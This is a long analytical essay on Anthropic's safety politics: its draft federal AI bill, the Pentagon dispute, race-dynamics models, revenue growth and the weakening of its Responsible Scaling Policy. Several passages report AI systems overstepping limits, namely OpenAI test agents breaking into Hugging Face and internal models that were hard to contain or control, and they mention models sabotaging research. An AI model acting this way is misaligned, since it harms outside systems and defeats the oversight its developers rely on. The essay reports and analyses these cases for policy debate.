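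陈 (2026) is more suspicious in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. 陈 names five companies that would clearly qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. 陈 argues that established companies can adapt most cheaply, while latecomers have to pay a ridiculously high price to enter. A latecomer with no revenue would indeed fall under the rules once it spent $1 billion a year, but by then it would be spending far more on chips and staff than on evaluators.

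Some less noticed parts of the framework would help Anthropic more. Anthropic wants channels for developers to report "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. This may well protect the public, because the copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but it would also protect Anthropic's product from cheap imitations. Anthropic also suggests that, in extreme cases, an agency could make developers restrict access to models they have already released. Anthropic could do this with Claude, but a developer that had published its model's weights couldn't, so two companies of the same size could face very different risks under the same rule. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models, but lawmakers would have to specify how.

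### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's draft federal bill, which was weaker in several ways than the June framework. AI safety advocates objected most.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes when the government could have blocked a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. 陈 notes that none of the AI accidents companies have made public would have qualified. Even if one had, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order.

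Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the thresholds came from California law. The numbers do, but California uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could step in. It is reasonable to make companies plan for a disaster that might kill 50 people, but much less reasonable to make the government wait until one is imminent before acting.

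*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would have required developers to use outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome" checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had called this danger "evaluator shopping" in June and had suggested rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to companies at random.

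The court would have had to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The framework had already listed court enforcement as one possible safeguard against an overbearing agency. But where the framework offered a choice between tougher and gentler methods, Anthropic mostly put the gentler ones in the bill.

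The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not laws on subjects such as child safety and civil rights. The FRONTIER Act would have overridden the same three laws, but Hashim says Anthropic went further by also trying to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules "meet or exceed" the strongest measures in its framework. By that standard, its draft did not justify overriding SB 53.

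Hashim does say the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, for example in its provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. Cimino told critics that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and promised a version that made clear states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also agreed that the bar for blocking models shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power.

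In December Amodei gave a less flattering explanation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said some congressional offices had asked for the text, his team had gone beyond its intended task, and he had not read it himself. This account makes a deliberate plot by Amodei less likely, but it is an odd admission from someone who thinks AI legislation may affect whether humanity survives.

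Sacks's version of the capture charge does not fit this bill well, because OpenAI, Google and Meta would have received the same protection as Anthropic, and small developers would have paid little or nothing. But Stigler's theory also covers an industry that obtains weak rules to keep out stronger ones. Large AI companies would have paid for evaluators and gained protection from the states and from most of the government, while the public would have borne the risk if a dangerous model stayed on sale. The draft comes closer to capture than anything else Anthropic has supported, and the capture would have worked by weakening regulation.

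### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had its own reasons to fear a government that could shut down its models. In 2025 it signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first frontier model on the military's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

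Amodei argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons. On surveillance, he said the law had fallen behind, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do anything illegal and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses what it buys.

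On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had normally reserved that label for foreign suppliers that might sabotage American systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's Pentagon contract and would also force military contractors to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

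The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal district court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

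The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, since any company that trains and updates a model can influence it. The government worried that Anthropic might use this ability to enforce its own views about war and surveillance.

### The June suspension

The second blow came from a different part of the government, whose export controls made Anthropic temporarily shut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Customers abroad learned that Washington could cut off their AI overnight. Kahn reports that the episode helped prompt the British government to study how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security. Mowshowitz, who wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models quickly, thinks this improvised suspension permanently damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal procedure that lets officials take a model down and argue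 about it in court soon afterward.

Anthropic's draft bill would have required the argument to take place before a model was suspended. It would also have barred agencies other than the Commerce Department from suspending a model. But Cimino said it did not replace the government's export controls or national security powers, so it might not have prevented a repeat of June. Hashim sees the draft as an attempt by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted to protect itself. This is a more sympathetic motive than greed, but a law written to restrain one hostile administration would also restrain later ones that had good reason to act.

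### Did capture fail, or was there none?

Anthropic warned investors of "political backlash" in its prospectus, which a company that had captured its regulators would have little need to do. Within five months, the government blacklisted it, ordered agencies to drop its products and restricted its best models. By September it had less influence over the executive branch than most of its rivals, even though it joined them that month in signing the White House's voluntary accord on AI.

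But this only shows that Anthropic hadn't captured the Trump administration. It could still have tried, and Sacks could say the strategy failed because officials like him saw through it. Anthropic also deals with more than one government. It did well in Sacramento while it was doing badly in Washington, and congressional offices were still asking it for legislative language after the Pentagon had blacklisted it.

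The Pentagon dispute is better evidence of what Anthropic will give up. Anthropic could have kept the contract by accepting the Pentagon's terms, and it must have known that refusing would anger an administration with great power over its business. A company that cared only about winning favor with officials would have accepted them. The refusal might still have appealed to customers and recruits who disliked the administration, but it was a very risky way to attract them.

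However, the quarrel had little to do with existential risk, and two companies that agreed about p(doom) could have taken opposite sides. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly on safety grounds, because he thought the models would make mistakes. He objected to surveillance on civil liberties grounds, which would apply even to a model that worked perfectly. The Pentagon mainly complained that a contractor wanted a veto.

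OpenAI's agreement makes it harder to tell how much the contract terms mattered. OpenAI accepted the phrase about lawful purposes, but said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If these limits were as strong as OpenAI claimed, the Pentagon was willing to accept such limits from a company it liked better. If they were weaker, Anthropic lost the contract over a real difference in terms. The California court found retaliation, which suggests that Anthropic's public criticism also mattered. The administration had been calling the company a fearmonger for months before the talks broke down.

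## Competition and the decision to release or hold back a model

On the day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A developer that gives something up on principle can't count on its rivals to do the same. Holding back a new AI model is hard because a competitor may be about to release a similar one.

### How a race erodes caution

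*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

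Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.9 and Team B has 0.7. If B takes no precautions, it scores 0.7, and the highest safety level at which A can still win is just below 0.2. The chance of disaster is then about 80%. If B chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores only 0.2, so A can win with a safety level of almost 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. B loses in both cases, but A's AI is more dangerous when B takes fewer precautions.

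B's choice depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level settles at its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A's lead is 0.2, so its safety level is 0.2 at an enmity of 1 and 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5. In the second case, B could overtake A by dropping its own safety level just below 0.2, but its AI would then have only a 20% chance of working. Letting A win gives a 40% chance of an outcome that B values half as much as its own success. The two options are worth the same to B, so it has no reason to cut its precautions further. The case where B chooses a safety level of 0.5 and A chooses 0.7 is stable when enmity is about 0.29.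 At an enmity of 0.2 or below, A takes every precaution.

Enmity between American companies should be well below 1, since hardly any executive would think Google's success as bad as the end of the world. It may be higher toward developers in China, because Amodei fears what an autocracy would do with powerful AI. Owning shares in a rival should lower it. Google, for example, makes money if Anthropic succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same mathematics to firms that might promise to share enormous profits from AI. Such a promise would make winning less valuable and losing less painful.

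### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The percentages show what makes a race more dangerous, but they are not forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
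| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding more teams usually does too. The danger falls if skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a team then gains little by being careless.

The surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams know least about where they stand. A leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know its position might cut them for no reason. AI companies usually publish test scores when they release a model, so they know roughly how they compare.

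*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified version of an AI race. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. If companies behave the same way, Anthropic's visible caution might encourage rivals to be careful, but overtaking a rival might make that rival more reckless. People who make the participation argument should account for that risk.

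### Customers and other omissions

Armstrong and colleagues describe a greatly simplified race. It has a single winner, while real companies sell a series of AI models and use the money to build better ones. The teams in the race know exactly how much risk they are taking, and they can't make agreements or lose lawsuits. Precautions always slow them down, but some real precautions also improve the product. For example, a model that reliably does what people ask is both safer and easier to sell.

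Their teams also have no customers who might pay for safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) analyzes a race in which companies share a market in proportion to their speed, but a careless company may be found out and lose all its customers. If a careless company moves twice as fast as a careful one, it gets two-thirds of the market rather than half. Leaving aside development costs and the risk of disaster, carelessness is then more profitable only if the chance of being found out is below 25%.

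Real customers have been more forgiving. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a very public failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled. Customers clearly didn't desert OpenAI, though it might have grown even faster without the attack.

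### The first Claude

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In its 2023 strategy statement, the company said it had prioritized using Claude for safety research over releasing it, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

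OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February, and Google hurried to announce its own chatbot. Anthropic had held Claude back for almost a year when it released the model to the public on March 14, 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

Because of the delay, Anthropic may have lost the chance to be the company people think of when they think of AI. In January 2024 its revenue was running at about $87 million a year, according to an estimate in an investment memo by Galileo Research (2026), while OpenAI's was around $2 billion. But Anthropic was much smaller, and even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular, so an earlier release of Claude might not have had the same success.

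The benefit was small too. By holding Claude back in the summer of 2022, Anthropic may have delayed the start of the commercial race by perhaps six months, but it couldn't prevent the race.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable 5

By April 2026 Anthropic had far more to lose by delaying a release. That month it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic wanted people who maintain important software to use Mythos to look for flaws in their code before attackers had a similar model.

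In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but with stronger safeguards, though the government soon made the company suspend it temporarily. The release came after a delay of about two months from the announcement of Mythos, or four from February, when Amodei says Anthropic already had models of this class.

A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI offered vetted security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Later in April it released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that model about as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had therefore given defenders a head start of only a few weeks over OpenAI's customers. That can still be useful in computer security, because once programmers fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on updated machines. A few weeks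 would probably help much less with alignment, because nobody knows how to solve that problem.

Amodei thinks Anthropic lost a significant part of its lead because of the delay, but the company's revenue did not obviously suffer. It was running at $30 billion a year in April and $47 billion a year in May. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and it may not have had enough computing power to offer Mythos to everyone anyway, in which case it gave up less by waiting than it seemed to. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company was still renting expensive extra capacity at short notice that summer.

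Anthropic may also have benefited commercially. According to the Galileo Research memo, the delay strengthened the company's reputation for responsibility among institutional investors. The memo is weak evidence because it is anonymous, but the claim is plausible.

In both 2022 and 2026, Anthropic kept a model off the market but could still use it internally. Delaying a release can lose a developer customers without slowing the research that leads to its next model. So the two delays are good evidence that Anthropic will postpone some sales for safety, but much weaker evidence that it would slow its research.

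### How fast Anthropic and OpenAI have grown

Fast-growing companies often report a run rate, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026) and can be much higher than the revenue they actually received that year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the whole year was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. That was still 12 times its 2024 revenue.

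OpenAI's run rates in this table come from its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Anthropic's first figure is the estimate for January 2024.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2023 | $0.09 billion | $2 billion |
| Run rate, end of 2024 | $1 billion | $6 billion |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | Over $20 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.8 billion |
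| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue went from well under half of OpenAI's to 1.7 times as much in one year. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic because Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue when a cloud company such as Amazon sells Claude, while 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners.

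The difference is probably too small to move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, says nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which would be around $8.5 billion in the third quarter. The cloud companies would have to keep more than four-fifths of that for OpenAI to rank higher.

OpenAI was catching up by the autumn, though. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, slightly below OpenAI's. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

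### What a reputation for safety is worth

A business that gives an AI model its private records, or lets the model act without supervision, has to trust the developer. InterCapital, an investment firm, argues that Anthropic's legal structure and safety research make Claude attractive to companies in regulated industries. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026.

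Many of those customers may simply like the product. InterCapital also reports surveys in which Claude does 42 to 54% of businesses' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, reached a run rate of $2.5 billion by February 2026, less than a year after its public launch. Hardly any customers can tell whether Anthropic would notice a model that was deceiving it, whereas a programmer can tell within an hour whether Claude Code writes software that works.

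There is a stronger case that a focus on safety helps with recruitment. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way around. Some of them surely hoped to get rich, but Anthropic has warned investors that many employees joined because of its commitment to safety, and that morale could suffer and people could resign if they came to feel it wasn't living up to that commitment. This gives the company a selfish reason to be careful, at least in ways its staff can see.

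### What caution costs

Anthropic also loses business because of its safeguards. A filter that stops terrorists from getting help with a virus will sometimes block a biologist working on a vaccine, and a filter against hackers can block the people who defend against them. Those customers can go to a competitor that refuses fewer requests.

Data retention causes a similar problem. A developer that keeps records of what people ask its models can search those records for signs of an attack, but many companies don't want a supplier storing their secrets. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's poor third quarter, along with OpenAI's impressive new model, Astra, and users' dislike of several recent Claude models.

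Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules. Its revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, so if the estimate applies to that period, these customers paid between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic gives up future revenue when it cuts such customers off. The whole Pentagon contract was worth much less, at most about 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, though the dispute also threatened other sales.

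Anthropic is growing fast enough to afford these known losses. It is harder to measure the business it never gets because a customer tried Claude, got a refusal and went elsewhere.

### Why growth does not show that caution pays

Anthropic is the large developer best known for caution, and it has grown faster than OpenAI since 2023. The growth figures can't show whether caution helped, because Anthropic also started from a tiny base and had a very good coding product when businesses badly wanted one.

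Anthropic's revenue growth in the two most recent quarters could be misread as evidence that customers reward a company for withholding its best model. Anthropic kept its most powerful class of model off general sale for most of the second quarter, and its revenue grew 144%. Fable 5 came out in June, and growth fell to 47% in the following quarter. Competition and the quality of the models very likely mattered more.

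OpenAI's recovery is another problem for the theory, because the reported causes did not require OpenAI to become known as the safer company. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the recovery to demand for newer models and business products, and The Straits Times also mentions aggressive price cuts.

Better evidence would come from comparing customers offered similar models at similar prices but with different safeguards. It would also help to know how many large buyers rejected a rival because they thought it was careless. Without such evidence, the figures support only the modest conclusion that Anthropic's caution has not stopped it from becoming an enormous business. That still weakens other companies' excuse that they can't afford to be as careful as Anthropic has been so far.

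### Waiting has become more expensive

When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, it had few customers and no huge computing bills. It has since promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Tully examined deals worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, this would be $44 billion a year, nearly ten times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Dina quotes the company's description of one arrangement: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

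A company with such commitments needs to keep selling better models. If it held one back for a year, it would still have to pay for the computers. Anthropic could afford a shorter delay, since it had access to $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit at the end of September, before its record share sale. OpenAI, which is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, would probably find waiting harder.

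Anthropic may worry more about falling behind its rivals than about running out of money. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals do, but that most of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development has to apply to the whole industry. Armstrong and colleagues' analysis would lead us to expect this. A company that slows down alone may just let a less careful developer win, so even one that wants to slow down will wait for an agreement.

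### Models that may be too dangerous to release

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to the report, both companies had models that were far more powerful than the ones they sold and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

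OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and makes it harder for rivals to copy, but it doesn't prevent spies from stealing the weights or the model from sabotaging the research it helps with. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a model can do serious damage outside the company before any customer has used it. An internal model also gets less scrutiny, because fewer outsiders can look for its faults.

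Models that a developer keeps for internal use can also speed up the race. Rijo reports that in November Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer could reach that point with a model it never sells. It would lose some revenue, but each internal model could help build a stronger one, and the public would see only the weaker models on sale.

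Secrecy about these models could in theory make the race safer, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' analysis take fewer risks when nobody knows who is ahead. But a more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), describes an analysis by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a disaster that would hurt them both. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

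The two results differ partly because the teams in the 2013 race choose their precautions once and have no agreement to keep. Companies that agree to slow down need to know whether the others are slowing down too. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models secret, each would have good reason to suspect the other of racing ahead.

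## Promises to pause, and how they changed

A company that expects competition to make it less cautious can say in advance when it will stop. Anthropic did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to stop even if competitors did not, and by that autumn it was arguing that the leading developers should slow down together.

### The four parts of a conditional promise

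A conditional safety commitment needs a capability threshold (something a model could do that would make it dangerous), a test for that ability, a safeguard the developer must have ready, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. For example, a developer might promise that if expert testers find a model can guide a chemistry student through making nerve gas, it won't sell the model until its filters reliably block such requests.

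People who disagree about AI can support the same promise to pause. Someone who thinks models will never become dangerous expects the promise never to require a pause, and someone who fears them wants it badly. But one weak part can ruin the promise, because even a developer with a strict threshold will never have to stop if its test is too easy to pass.

### The 2023 version

Anthropic (2023) wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to prevent catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe.

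A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in method. The tests were supposed to give a warning with a sixfold safety margin. Suppose the danger begins at 600 units and the warning at 100. A model that just avoids the warning at 99 units would next be tested at 396, which is above the warning level but still below the danger.

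Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. It could release the model only if world-class experts had tried for dozens of hours on each dangerous subject and failed to get seriously harmful help from it.

If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a companion statement from Anthropic, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

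Anthropic's board could always rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival would have been very unlikely to qualify.

### Two years of smaller changes

Anthropic loosened several parts of the policy before it dropped the promise to pause. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and doubled the maximum time between them to six months. It also said in a footnote that it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

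That month Anthropic admitted some lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late, but judged that none had made its models meaningfully less safe. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its level 3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3 protections.

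Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

By early 2026 the tests had become less conclusive. On February 10 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

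### What the 2026 version says

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, separates what the company plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter standards are mostly in its recommendations for the industry.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (an example of each) | Access to the model "would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" | The model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
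| Test | Tests for dangerous abilities at fixed intervals | A written assessment of the risks every three to six months |
| Safeguard | Listed measures that Anthropic must have ready | Company plans, plus a recommendation that every developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely |
| Consequence | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | On the industry-wide standards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
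| Careless rivals | Their dangerous models do not make it "acceptable for ours" to be dangerous | Anthropic may take into account risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems" |

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to stop training or delay a release when its safeguards fell behind. It also gave up the aim of keeping its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what others did. It dropped its promise to keep its finances ready for a pause as well, and has since signed $441 billion of computing deals that it can't cancel.

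Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost the lead. If every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

In April Anthropic clarified that it could pause in other circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This statement of intent sets no threshold or test, so outsiders couldn't show that Anthropic had broken it.

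The July revision also changed the threshold for automated research. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled its normal speed, probably because of automation. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if a normal year multiplies effective compute by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon reach this kind of acceleration. Under the 2023 policy, crossing a threshold without the required security would have stopped training. Under the current policy, crossing this one mainly obliges the company to carry out its own safety plans and publish more about the risks, unless one of the two promises to delay applies.

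### Roadmaps and risk reports

Anthropic replaced the old promise with two public documents. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates, which the company calls "not hard commitments". By January 2027, for example, Anthropic wants to be keeping records of all its critical AI development work and using AI to check them for signs of sabotage by people or models.

Anthropic has already changed the roadmap. In May 2026 it moved one security target from that month to the end of September, saying that other security work was more urgent. It also decided not to set a new goal on data retention because it thought its internal processes would be enough. Anthropic explained both decisions publicly, and they may have been sensible, but they show how easily a company can move a deadline it sets for itself.

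Risk reports constrain Anthropic more because outsiders can criticize the reasoning in them. In these reports, Anthropic must explain the dangers of its models, what it is doing about those dangers, and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If its case depends heavily on the risk that rivals would create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Since April, the Trust has also had the power to require an outside review and to approve the reviewers.

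In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined that section and some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing the argument, not finding that the model was dangerous. Few companies pay for a process that lets outsiders publish such a sentence about them. The policy did not require Anthropic to withdraw the model in response, because the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

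### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do frontier safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

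Anthropic's other reason was that it had found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", because it couldn't know years ahead which tests and protections would work. This is a good reason to rewrite the tests and safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the company had to drop the promise to pause, since it could have promised to stop whenever it couldn't make a strong argument for safety.

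Critics respond that a promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, and that this is when the new promise lapses. The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the old commitment as a brake and criticizes Anthropic for replacing it with goals that the company grades itself on.

The critics are mostly right about the effect. One of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay applies when it is clearly ahead. The other applies when all its close competitors are careful, so a single reckless one is enough to cancel it. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Anthropic can also seldom be sure of a clear lead, since OpenAI released a model that nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview within weeks.

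Defenders can say that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and that an honest conditional promise is better than a strict one the company would break. But a promise can be useful even if its maker can withdraw it, because withdrawing it is embarrassing and employees who took it seriously may leave. Anthropic could also have included the condition about rivals in the main promise in 2023, but instead it said nearly the opposite.

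Anthropic's argument about rivals is weaker against a short pause than a long one, because the company delayed its Mythos-class models for months in 2026 and kept growing. It could have promised, for example, to wait up to three months for missing safeguards, whatever its competitors did. That would have limited Anthropic's losses and kept a consequence that outsiders could check.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

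OpenAI had already made a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to stay more protective than that developer.

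OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's third policy in some ways. OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival has done something dangerous, whereas Anthropic changed its promise because it expected rivals to do so. OpenAI also sets a minimum standard of being safer than the rival, though this is a weak standard if the rival is reckless. Anthropic's procedure is stronger because it involves approval by its board and Trust and may include outside review.

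If each company uses its clause to lower its requirements when the other does, both can end up with weak safeguards while claiming to have followed their policies. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective would slow this down if outsiders could check it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators a place inside the company and roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

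Testing only the finished model misses many problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

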